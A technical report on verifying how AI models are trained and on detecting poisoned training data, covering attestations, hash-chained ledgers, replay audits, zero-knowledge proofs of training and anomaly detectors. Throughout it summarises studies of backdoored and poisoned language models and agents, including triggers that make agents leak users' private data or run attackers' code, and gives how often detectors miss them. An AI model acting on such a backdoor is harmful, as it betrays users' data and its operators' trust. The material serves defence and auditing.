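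A model signature covers the finished files, while a build attestation is a signed statement about how they were made. In-toto is an open format for statements that identify an output by its hash and attach a claim about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a claim that lists the build's inputs, its parameters and the system that ran it. For fine-tuning, the build is the training run, the inputs are the starting model, data and code, and the output is the new weights.

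SLSA also grades the build system. Level 1 requires only that an attestation exist. At level 2, a hosted platform signs it. At level 3, the platform also keeps the signing key out of reach of the scripts it runs, so developers can't easily forge records of their own runs.

All the signatures on the shop's model would be valid even if account 12 had poisoned its 300 answers. They would prove that the shop published these weights and that the platform vouched for this description of the run, but not that the data was clean or that the model behaves safely. The list of inputs could also be incomplete, since a script may download another file during the run. Chaudhuri and colleagues explicitly leave the quality of a model's behaviour out of their paper.

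Safe file formats have a similar limit. Some older model files could run hidden code when opened. The safetensors format and various scanners now guard against this, but *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that these defences do not examine behaviour the model has learned. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for triggers using only the model's files (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, 2026), so the paper overstates the problem when it says that nothing can detect such behaviour until the trigger appears.

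### A ledger with chained entries

An attestation describes a run as a whole, whereas the ledger designed by Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* records it step by step. The ledger is part of a system for valuing training data.

Before training starts, the ledger stores a Merkle root of the dataset and a commitment to the starting weights. The commitment is a hash of the weights together with a random number, so the developer can publish it without revealing the weights and can't later claim to have started from others. After each step, or at chosen checkpoints, the ledger gains an entry with the step number, the documents in the batch, the test scores and a commitment to the new weights. A chain of hashes ties the entries together:

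```
h(0) = commitment to the starting weights
h(t) = SHA-256( h(t-1) followed by entry t )
```

Altering entry 40 of 100 changes h(40) and every hash after it. But someone who controls the whole ledger can recompute all of them, so the auditor needs a copy of the final hash from the day the run ended. Xu and colleagues suggest putting that copy on a blockchain, though they haven't built this.

The auditor makes four checks:

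1. Recompute the dataset's root and compare it with the one in the ledger.
2. Recompute the chain from the first entry to the last.
3. Compare the starting and final commitments with the models the developer claims to have used and produced.
4. Look for contradictions between the recorded scores, the valuation results and the entries.

Xu and colleagues warn that these checks protect the record but don't verify the computation. A developer could train on one dataset, record another and link the false entries in a valid chain. Showing that the logged run took place requires a separate kind of proof.

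The design could also miss changes to a document's text, because the ledger computes the dataset's root from the documents' identifiers. If an identifier is just a file name, somebody could rewrite the text under that name without changing the root. Using the hash of each text as its identifier would make the root change whenever the text does.

The only test of the system was small, with 12 training examples in each of three subjects and a simple classifier in place of a language model. It evaluated the pricing method but did not check whether the ledger exposes tampering. Computing overhead would matter more with a full-size model, because every ledger entry needs a new hash of the weights, and the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each.

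### Three ways to poison an agent

In *Malice in Agentland* (2025, since revised), Boisvert, Puri and colleagues tested three ways to poison an agent during fine-tuning. Each attack aimed to make the agent send a user's private information to the attacker's server when a trigger appeared. They used two standard sets of tasks, τ-Bench for customer service and WebArena for web browsing.

An attacker can poison training data by posing as a supplier and adding bad recordings to the dataset. For customer service, researchers added poisoned examples to 4,000 clean ones. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned examples and worked 1.02% of the time with 80, but with 100 it worked 97.13% of the time. The attack needed more poisoned examples in web browsing, where it first had an effect at 225 and worked 99.1% of the time at 454 (1% of the data).

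Because the threshold is so sharp, a check that removed only 20 of the 100 poisoned customer-service examples might have nearly disabled the attack. Removing 20 would hardly have affected an attacker who had planted 200. The relevant entry is the manifest, which would show which file the examples came from and who supplied it, although a reviewer would need some reason to suspect that supplier.

An attacker can publish a backdoored model that a developer then fine-tunes on clean data. In tests, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on customer-service tasks after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples, nearly all of which showed general tool calling. In web browsing it worked every time, even after fine-tuning on a clean version of the data that had originally been poisoned. These models were heavily poisoned, at rates of 50% and 25%, and a weaker backdoor might fade sooner.

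If a model was poisoned before it was published, its hash would match the published one, so checking the hash wouldn't reveal the poisoning. But if someone else later discovered it, the developer could use the recorded hash to find every fine-tuning run that had started from that model.

In a **poisoned environment** attack, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output, without touching the dataset or the model. The teacher model obeys the instructions while recording its work, and the smaller model learns from the recordings. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with 200 poisoned recordings in customer service, and 91.65% of the time with 1,242 in web browsing. Before this training, the same hidden instructions had worked on the smaller models only 17% and 41% of the time, so fine-tuning had made the models more vulnerable.

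An ordinary run record would contain nothing suspicious, because the developer's own system made the recordings and every hash would match. A useful manifest has to list each page the teacher visited, each tool it called, and what each returned. An investigator who found one bad recording could then find all the others that used the same page or tool.

### How the detectors performed

Boisvert and colleagues also ran four guardrail models, which are trained to flag unsafe content, over the fine-tuning data. Each cell in the table below gives the share of poisoned examples the model flagged, followed by its false positive rate.

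| Guardrail model | Poisoned data, web | Poisoned data, customer service | Poisoned environment, web | Poisoned environment, customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% / 0.62% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0.0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0.0% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% / 9.32% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

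The one good result was that AprielGuard flagged 69.3% of the recordings from poisoned web pages, which contained the attacker's hidden instructions in plain text. Filtering with it would still have left more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned recordings. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that this is enough to compromise a model, since 225 examples had some effect in their other web experiment. But they didn't report training a model on the filtered data, so the attack's success after filtering is unknown. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean customer-service examples because they contained addresses and card numbers, which are normal in customer service.

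Larger models did better at judging an agent's actions as it worked, but not reliably. On the web tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action with no false positives, while the larger GPT-5 caught only 29.09%. On the customer service tasks, GPT-5 mini caught no malicious actions and flagged 89.19% of the harmless ones. Sending data to a server is normal for an agent, and whether it is malicious depends on what the user asked for.

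Boisvert and colleagues tried a detector called Watch the Weights on the backdoored starting models. It subtracts the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it and finds the few directions in which they changed most. It then measures how strongly the model's internal activity follows those directions on clean tasks, which sets a normal range, and flags any task outside that range. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks, so its alarms were almost uninformative. They blame the clean data, which didn't resemble the real tasks closely enough. A developer with good run records could choose a closer match, but nobody has shown that this would be enough.

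### Coding agents and downloaded checkpoints

Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026) warned in a Microsoft post, *Trained to betray*, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints could make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which measured the threat from checkpoints. The team backdoored two open models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, and tested them in code repositories not used in training.

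When Syros and colleagues added one poisoned example for every four clean ones, the attack succeeded in 32.7% to 63.4% of trials, depending on the model and the harmful command. With one for every two, it succeeded in 84.1% to 94.8%. The models almost never issued the harmful command without the trigger. Both amounts of poisoned data are much larger than the 100 examples in *Malice in Agentland*, but the team tested only these two, so the results don't show the minimum the attack needs.

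Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary coding. The smaller model fell from 42.9% to 38.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. Brief further training on ordinary tasks raised its score to 40.9%, while the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 94.8% to 96.2%. On a second test, which involves work in a terminal, the smaller model ended up scoring 35.6%, compared with 31.0% for its clean version. The larger model didn't recover as well and finished below its clean version on both tests. A buyer who chose a model by its scores could therefore end up with a backdoored one, though the larger model's lower scores might have put some buyers off.

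The training data contained a more obvious sign, because the poisoned examples included written reasoning that openly mentioned the trigger. Without that reasoning, the success rate fell to 1% or less in unfamiliar repositories. A developer with the dataset could search for such passages, but someone who downloads only the checkpoint could not.

The study also gives a reason to record the conditions of every evaluation. The team tied one version of the backdoor to Claude Code, so that it worked only when a certain tool was available. With the tool present, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of trials on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger. Without the tool, or in another agent program, it never succeeded. A record entry of "passed security tests" would be of little use without the program and tools used in those tests.

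When a developer trains on a poisoned dataset, the manifest identifies the file. But if they download a poisoned checkpoint, the training happened on the attacker's computers, and the developer's record contains only the checkpoint's hash. The developer could ask the supplier for its run record, but an attacker can refuse to provide one or make one up.

### Edits made without training

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without a training run. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a technique that does this by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units that make up its network. Microsoft said it had not seen attackers use the technique.

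If an insider edits the finished model, its hash will no longer match the one recorded for the final checkpoint. To find the edit itself, the developer needs a trusted copy of the starting weights as well as their hash. Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with the model it supposedly came from, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Normal fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while this kind of edit tends to make large changes in a few places.

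Microsoft also suggests having AI agents inspect the weights. Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false positive rates or costs. He added that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the method would catch an edit designed to avoid it.

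## Proving that a training record is true

Suppose the supplier of a ready-made model shows a buyer its run record, and every hash matches. The supplier could still have trained on 300 poisoned examples and left them out of the record, or written the record for a run that never took place. Even a ledger with chained entries can contain such false records. Several research groups have looked for ways to prove that the recorded training happened.

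### Two claims about the data

Each training step updates the weights using one batch of examples. The training program also carries forward an optimizer state, a set of running averages it uses to calculate how far to move each weight. A complete proof of training would show that the run began with the declared weights, that every update applied the declared program to a declared batch, and that the last update produced the model the buyer received.

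A proof that a training record is true would support two claims: that the model trained on the declared data, and that it trained on nothing else. Requiring proof of the first would expose a supplier who skipped promised safety training. Exposing hidden poison requires the supplier to prove the second, which evidence for the first may not support. For example, a model that can recite a bicycle shop's repair answers has almost certainly trained on them, but it may also have trained on undeclared data.

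In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) cite earlier findings that tests of a finished model can neither reliably confirm nor rule out that a particular record was in its training data, especially for large models. They conclude that the trainer has to commit to the data and the steps beforehand.

### Replaying parts of the log

The most direct check is to redo some of the work. In the scheme that Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Proof-of-Learning*, the trainer saves checkpoints during the run, along with the data points used between them, signatures of those points, and the settings. An auditor picks a stretch of the log, loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition that every step of a valid log has to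 meet:

```
distance( saved weights i+1 , replay of step i ) ≤ ε
```

The tolerance ε allows for the small rounding differences that graphics processors (GPUs) can introduce even in an honest run.

Logs of this kind can be forged. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) cites two later papers in which forged logs passed the check and cost less to produce than honest training. The tolerance is an obvious possible weakness, because the auditor has to accept anything within it. A log that passes is still some evidence of training, but it is not proof when the supplier has a reason to cheat.

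Replay is also awkward in practice. A thousand checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model would take up about 16 terabytes, not counting optimizer states. The auditor also needs the weights and the training data, which many suppliers won't hand over. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, looked at the extreme case of two rival governments and concluded that they would need a data centre that both trusted not to leak anything, which they call a tall order. A company and its supplier have a milder version of the same problem.

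### What a checkpoint remembers

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe a test that takes less compute because it requires no retraining. They measured how strongly each checkpoint had memorised each stretch of the training data. On average, memorisation of a stretch was strongest in the checkpoint saved immediately after it and weaker in later checkpoints. An auditor can look for this peak to check a trainer's claim that a certain stretch of data led to a certain checkpoint.

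The pattern appeared in GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, and in two open research models with 70 million and 1 billion parameters. It was clearer in the 1-billion-parameter model, and the test needed only 10% of the data. It persisted when GPT-2 was trained for two passes over the same data. A GPT-2 run with the data in a different order confirmed that the peaks depend on that order.

A peak in the right place shows that the checkpoint was trained on at least some of the declared stretch, but the peak would still appear if the supplier had added poison to that stretch. Liu and Sharma (2026) make this objection in *Training Witnesses*, and in their experiments the memory test did not reliably detect added data. The test is therefore useful against a supplier who fabricates a training history, but much less useful against one who trains on the declared data plus a little undeclared data.

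### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let a supplier convince the buyer that a computation was correct without revealing the data or the weights. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing proofs of training cover the whole process, from the committed data and a random seed to the final model.

To build a proof of a training update, the trainer first rewrites the update as equations over whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours wrap around at twelve. The trainer then commits to every intermediate value, which fixes the values without revealing them. Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the result is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30. In each round,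 the auditor sends a random number and the trainer has to give a consistent reply. A trainer who starts from a false total will almost certainly give an inconsistent reply in at least one round. For operations that don't reduce to sums, the trainer proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

In *zkDL* (2023), Sun, Bai and colleagues presented what they described as the first such proof for deep learning training. Liu and Sharma report that it took a little under a second per update for a network of 10 million parameters, which they consider too slow for language models.

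Akgül and colleagues made the task smaller by limiting it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The trainer first publishes a Merkle root of the dataset and a hash of the starting model. For each update, the trainer proves that every example in the batch belongs to the committed dataset, that the declared program produced the changes, and that the update started from the previous one's result. The system then folds these proofs into a single proof that covers the whole run.

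The proof addresses both claims about the data, because an undeclared example would not belong to the committed dataset and an undeclared update would break the chain. A developer might also use the proof to enforce a cap on the number of examples from any one contractor. This would limit how many poisoned examples that contractor could insert, provided the source labels were accurate.

The final proof is about 4 to 6 megabytes and takes under 200 milliseconds to check. Generating it takes much longer, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per update. The simplified arithmetic also made the fine-tuned model slightly worse, raising its perplexity by 2% to 3%. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that these timings are given without a model size, so it's hard to know how much they show.

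VeriLoRA, a similar system covered in the same review, does have results for models of known size. On one data-centre GPU, it took 122 to 249 seconds to prove a single update for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the update took. At that rate, a short fine-tuning run of 1,000 updates would take a few minutes to carry out and 34 to 69 hours to prove. That might be acceptable for a model that controls something important, but few developers would wait that long for every experiment.

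*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs generally reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the auditor has to know which procedure the proof covers.

### The claim that frontier proofs are possible

Pretraining a leading model involves far more computation than a LoRA run. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that pretraining could still be verified for about 2% to 10% of the training cost. An earlier estimate they cite put the overhead at around 500,000 times the training cost.

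Most of the difference comes from proving only samples of the run. Before training, the developer would publish Merkle roots of the data and the starting weights, along with a hash of a private description of the model's design. During training, the GPUs would hash selected intermediate results, while separate devices hashed the traffic between machines. Because the developer doesn't produce the traffic record, a fabricated training run would have to match traffic that an outsider had observed. The auditor would later pick some steps, and the developer would rerun them and prove in zero knowledge that the results agreed with both records.

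The evidence doesn't fully support the title, because nobody has built the full system. The largest part of the estimated overhead comes from making GPUs give identical results every time. Measurements found that this adds 1.6% to 8.2%, but for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, while the estimate is for a 405-billion-parameter model. For the hashing, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured an overhead of 1.6% to 3.3% but used 0.5% to 1.5% in the estimate, assuming they can write a faster program. The total also leaves out the overhead of making the proofs.

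They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each token), both now important in leading systems. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes checking the evidence on computers with no outside connection, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback "if and when they mature".

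### A signed record of every update

Liu and Sharma returned to replay and tried to reduce its overhead enough for ordinary training. They released their system in September 2026, mainly to let researchers check one another's claims, but it is also meant to expose attacks, including the use of hidden training data.

A recording program runs alongside the training job and writes an entry for every update. The entry contains:

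- fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before the update
- a hash of the batch, and a short hash of every window of tokens in it
- fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state afterwards
- the result of a replay, if the program chose this update for one

Each entry also includes the hash of the previous entry and a signature made with a key that the program uses only once. The fingerprints at the start of an entry must match those at the end of the previous one, so an unrecorded update between two entries would leave a mismatch. If somebody later discovers a poisoned document, an auditor can use the window hashes to search the record for its wording without having the rest of the dataset, although a paraphrase wouldn't match.

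Recording the full weights at every update would be far too slow, so the program records a **projection** of them. It multiplies each row of weights by fixed sets of random numbers, which gives a much shorter row of weighted sums, and hashes those sums to make a fingerprint. Changing one weight changes the sums and therefore the fingerprint. A change can leave one sum the same only if it involves at least two weights whose effects cancel out, and it can leave 100 sums the same only if it involves at least 101 weights in the same row. The proof of this assumes exact arithmetic. Real hardware rounds numbers, and the evidence that the result still holds there comes from experiments.

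The other half of the check is replaying some of the updates. Once both sets of fingerprints are in the entry, the program derives a random number from the entry and uses it to decide whether to replay the update. It replayed 1% of updates in the tests, and the trainer can't tell in advance which ones it will choose. For each replay, the program reruns the declared computation on the same batch and compares the fingerprint, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. All this happens on the trainer's computers. The auditor only has to check the finished record, which needed a single processor core in the tests.

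### What the auditor has to trust

The recording program is meant to stop the trainer from falsifying the record, but it runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer controls the training script, data, memory and storage, but can't forge or alter the recorder. Their proof relies on a cryptographic guarantee that the recorder ran correctly. The working version instead uses obfuscated code with hidden keys, which is faster but gives weaker protection. The overhead they measured is for this weaker version.

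No professional has audited that protection. The researchers asked an AI agent running Kimi K3, an open-weight model, to produce a false record that would pass, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. This is weak evidence that the protection works, since a supplier selling a backdoored model could spend months trying and hire professionals who break such software. Users of Intel's Atlas prototype have to trust the hardware instead.

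Information can get into the model in two other ways. The training program could contain data, so the system measures the program's size to stop anyone from hiding a dataset inside it. The starting weights could already contain a backdoor, and the system offers no guarantee against this. It requires the auditor to have the starting weights and assumes the auditor would notice anything substantial hidden in them. This is a large assumption for a fine-tuned model, because inspecting weights for backdoors is an unsolved problem.

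### Detection and overhead

Liu and Sharma tested the system by replacing, adding and removing training sequences. With 1% of updates replayed, it caught replacements with near certainty at the amounts earlier studies had found sufficient for poisoning. It also reliably caught additions, which the memory test did not. The system almost always detected random changes to the weights of a 100-million-parameter model.

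The projection is visible in the record, so a cheat could try to design around it. The researchers tried this by training a 100-million-parameter model to behave differently on chosen passages while keeping its fingerprint the same. The check detected every altered model they reported, and forcing the fingerprints closer together limited the planted behaviour unless the model also got worse at its normal task. The result is encouraging, but the system's designers ran the test themselves, on a small model.

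Recording made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory for a model of 2.02 billion parameters. The tests covered models from 100 million to about 2 billion parameters on one or two GPUs. The 19% figure comes from a set-up in which two GPUs spend much of their time exchanging data, so the recorder can do its copying while they wait. Nobody has yet measured the overhead on the thousands of GPUs used to train a leading model.

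### How many false updates a replay catches

A simple formula shows what replaying 1% of updates can achieve. Let p be the share of updates replayed and k the number of false ones, and assume that replaying a false update always exposes it. Each false update then escapes with probability 1 − p, and all of them escape with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times:

```
chance of catching at least one = 1 - (1 - p)^k
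```

| Share of updates replayed | 1 false update | 10 false updates | 250 false updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 22.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 91.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | Over 99.9% |

Random replay is good at exposing a trainer who cheats throughout a run but poor at finding a single false update. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one false update, the system would have to replay about 26% of the run if ten updates were false, and 95% if only one were.

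The figures in the last column may not apply to the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, because one batch can hold many documents. If the 250 were grouped ten to a batch, there would be only 25 false updates, and a 1% replay would have a 22.2% chance of catching at least one. Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly through training, so their near-certain detection may not carry over to poison concentrated in a few batches.

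Repeated attempts would also weaken the check, because a trainer with 250 false updates escapes detection 8.1% of the time, or about once in 12 attempts. The auditor therefore has to issue a new random number for each run, allow only one attempt with it and count an abandoned run as a failure.

The formal guarantee in *Training Witnesses* is much weaker than the simple formula. It covers the worst case, in which a cheat has found a change that the projection misses altogether. Only the single randomly chosen weight can then expose the change. If the change touches g of the model's N weights, the guarantee becomes:

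```
chance of catching at least one ≥ 1 - (1 - p × g/N)^k
```

Suppose a model has 100 million weights and the smallest change the projection can miss touches 100 of them. With 1% of updates replayed, the guaranteed chance of catching 250 false updates is about 0.00025%, compared with 91.9% from the simple formula. Detection rates were far higher in the experiments because real poisoned batches alter weights all over the model. But the mathematics doesn't guarantee those rates, which were measured only on the attacks the researchers tried.

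Nguyen and colleagues reached a formula of the same form in November 2026 with much smaller networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. In their system, the trainer commits to checkpoints and a second scientist replays ten randomly chosen segments of 50 updates each. If the trainer invented 10% of the run, the formula predicts that at most 35% of such runs will pass. In practice, 31% to 49% passed, depending on the type of network. Replaying 29 segments would raise the predicted detection rate to 95%. A single altered segment, which might be enough for a backdoor, would be caught only 1.5% to 12% of the time.

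The same study found that statistics reported during training could not replace the replays. When a trainer filled the missing part of a run with slightly altered statistics from the genuine part, the best detector was barely better than chance at telling it from an honest run. The person checking the record also had to train a reference model, so checking took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again. The replays took less than 1.5 seconds.

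### Poison in the declared data

All these methods compare the training with what the trainer declared, so poison in the declared data passes all of them. Suppose the bicycle shop proves that it fine-tuned its model on the 11 approved files and account 12's 300 answers. If account 12 poisoned the answers, replaying the run will reproduce the poisoned weights exactly, and the checkpoints will show the memorization expected from training on those answers. A zero-knowledge proof will confirm that each of the 300 answers belongs to the committed dataset.

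In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues corrupted some of the training labels, and the replays caught every such run, even when only 10% of the labels were wrong. This worked because the second scientist replayed the segments with the original, correct labels. If the corrupted labels had been in the declared dataset, the second scientist would have trained on them too, and the results would have matched.

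A sound proof narrows the search for poison to the starting model and the listed files, because it shows the shop's customers that no other examples entered the run. Somebody still has to examine the files and work out which answers are dangerous.

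## Finding anomalous training examples

Once the bicycle shop knows which files went into its model, it still has to find the dangerous answers in them. A mechanic can read all 300 answers from one account. For 50,000 answers, or a crawl of the web, the shop needs a program that either picks out the most suspicious examples for someone to read or deletes them automatically. Most such programs look for anomalies, on the theory that an attacker's examples differ from everybody else's.

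### Unusual compared with what

An anomaly is an example that scores above a threshold on some measure of strangeness, relative to a reference set. Whether an example counts as anomalous depends heavily on the reference set. By word counts, a bicycle shop's answer full of "tubeless" and "sealant" is very strange among general questions and answers, but ordinary among answers from other bicycle shops. The measure matters too, since the same answer may be of average length in both sets. Lowering the threshold catches more poisoned examples but also flags more clean ones.

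The score doesn't show whether an example is rare, wrong or malicious. The shop's only answer about penny-farthings is rare but good. An answer that recommends 80 bar instead of 8 because of a contractor's typo is wrong. Account 12's answers are malicious, but they may not be anomalous. If all 300 follow the shop's usual template and differ from good answers by one number, the penny-farthing answer will look much more anomalous than any of them.

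### Counting words and asking a model

The simplest detector counts each word in the suspect dataset and in a reference set of similar size, then divides the first count by the second, treating a reference count of zero as one. It flags examples that contain words with a high ratio. Suppose "valve" appears 900 times in the shop's answers and 600 times in the reference set, a ratio of 1.5. An unfamiliar tyre name appears 300 times in the answers and never in the reference set, so its ratio is 300. A threshold of 20 would flag every answer with the tyre name, even if the name belonged to a real tyre that went on sale last month.

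A language model can instead review the meaning of the examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1-mini read 1,000 examples and list any suspicious themes, then go through the whole dataset and remove whatever matched. In a stronger version, they gave the model a full description of the attack. They also strengthened the word count by using a clean version of the same dataset as the reference set.

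Before turning to their own attack, they checked both detectors on other researchers' poisoned data. Each cell below gives the share of poisoned examples caught, followed by the false positive rate.

| Poisoned data | Defender's knowledge | Word counts | Review by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with a nonsense trigger word | None | 100% / 0.0% | 100% / 6.0% |
| Facts that lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona | Full | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.07% |
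| A dataset about Israeli dishes | Full | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

The 6.0% depends partly on how "clean" is defined, because the clean examples that the reviewer removed were misaligned. On a dataset with no poison, word counts flagged 3.6% of the examples and the reviewer flagged 7.8%. Both methods are therefore useful against poison with a telltale word or theme, and they need few enough resources to run before any training.

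### Looking at a model's activations

Two detectors from 2018 examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes an example. A poisoned model has to react to the trigger, so examples with the trigger may produce different activations from those without it.

**Activation clustering** trains a model on the suspect data and runs every training example through it. For each label, it then sorts the examples into groups, usually two, with similar activations from the last layer. If the pictures labelled "dog" split into a large group of dogs and a small group of horses with a red square in the corner, the small group is suspect.

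**Spectral signatures** gives every example a score:

1. Take the model's internal representation of each example, which is a list of numbers.
2. Centre the representations by subtracting their average from each.
3. Find the top singular vector v, the direction in which the centred representations vary most.
4. Project each centred representation onto v and square the result.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain.

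```
score of example i = ( (representation i - average) · v )²
```

Real representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the five invented examples below have two each, which is enough to show the arithmetic. The average of the five is (2, 2), and v is (0.71, 0.71), which points along the diagonal.

| Example | Representation | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | (1, 2) | (-1, 0) | 0.5 |
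| Clean B | (2, 1) | (0, -1) | 0.5 |
| Clean C | (0, 1) | (-2, -1) | 4.5 |
| Clean D | (1, 0) | (-1, -2) | 4.5 |
| Poisoned | (6, 6) | (4, 4) | 32 |

The poisoned example is so far from the rest that it pulls v towards itself and gets by far the highest score. The method works only if the poison causes more variation than anything else in the data. Suppose the centred representations were (-10, 0) for a question about road bikes, (10, 0) for one about mountain bikes, (0, -1) for three everyday questions and (0, 3) for a poisoned one. The direction v would be (1, 0). The road and mountain bike questions would score 100 each, the poisoned one would score zero, and the detector would delete two good examples.

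### How the older methods have fared

When first introduced, both methods worked against attacks that used small patches on images, but later results are uneven. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested them on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In one version, the attack cut the model's accuracy on pictures with the trigger to 19.9%. Activation clustering left it at 19.7%, and spectral signatures raised it to only 31.0%. In another version, where the poisoned pictures kept their correct labels, spectral signatures raised this accuracy from 41.9% to 85.6%, close to normal, while activation clustering raised it to 51.1%.

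They did worse on sound. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used 85,511 one-second recordings of spoken words. About 5,400 of them had a quiet clap over the speech and the false label "left".

Their own detector relies on the poisoned recordings having false labels. It learns representations of the recordings without using the labels, sorts them into 1,000 clusters, and discards any recording whose label differs from the majority in its cluster. A recording of "seven" labelled "left" should fall among other recordings of "seven", where its label stands out. The detector then uses the remaining recordings to find a space that separates the labels better, and repeats the clustering there.

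| Defence | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.75% |
| Random removal of 30% | 29.78% | 30.04% | 99.51% |
| Activation clustering | 4.23% | 24.39% | 99.26% |
| Spectral signatures | 70.27% | 43.29% | 99.51% |
| Clustering without labels | 99.72% | 5.50% | 0.25% |

Activation clustering did worse than chance, since it was more likely to discard a clean recording than a poisoned one. Spectral signatures found most of the poisoned recordings but left about 1,600, and a few dozen were enough for the attack to work. The new detector left only about 15, but it also discarded about 4,400 clean recordings.

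The detector was less reliable when Thebaud and colleagues changed the trigger. With a barking dog instead of the clap, it removed 97.56% of the poison, but the attack succeeded 22.06% of the time. With the clap at half volume instead of a tenth, it removed 0.02%, and the attack succeeded 99.51% of the time. This is probably because the louder clap drowned out the words, so the poisoned recordings formed their own clusters, in which "left" was the majority label.

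The detector also removed 5.45% of the recordings when none were poisoned, which lowered accuracy from 94.56% to 93.76%. Removing recordings from only the most suspicious label reduced the loss of clean data to about 0.3% in most tests. In one test, however, this method selected the wrong label, and the attack succeeded 97.53% of the time.

Free text has no equivalent of the twelve labels in this dataset, so the method doesn't apply directly to a language model's training data. It could suit a narrower job, such as checking customer questions that contractors have sorted into categories.

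### Provable detection

All the results so far come from testing detectors on particular attacks. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) argue that any attack that works well enough must leave evidence that a statistical test can find. They call their test the Conformal Separability Test.

The test needs a dataset known to be clean as well as the suspect one, and a model trained on each. Take a photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it. For each possible label, the test computes a p-value, which is the share of examples in a dataset that fit their own labels no better than the photograph fits this one. A p-value near zero means that the label is implausible. The figures here are invented:

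| Label | p-value, clean data | p-value, suspect data | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Speed limit | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The test takes the highest number in the last column, 0.02, and compares it with a threshold ε. If ε is 0.05, no label is plausible under both datasets, and the test flags the photograph. For two independent clean datasets, this should happen with a probability of at most:

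```
1 - (1 - ε)²
```

At ε = 0.05 that is 9.75%, so the guarantee on its own allows many false alarms.

The proof that an attack will trigger the test assumes an effective attack, defined as one where the attacker's label is implausible under the clean data and is the only plausible label under the suspect data. The two sets of plausible labels then can't overlap. The proof may not cover an attack that works only some of the time or that leaves the true label plausible too.

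The theorem's other assumptions are also demanding. The order of the clean examples must carry no information, and the list of labels must be finite, but a language model writing free text has no short list of labels. The theorem covers attackers who alter existing examples, but Esfandiari and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't straightforwardly cover attackers who add new ones, as someone does by publishing poisoned web pages.

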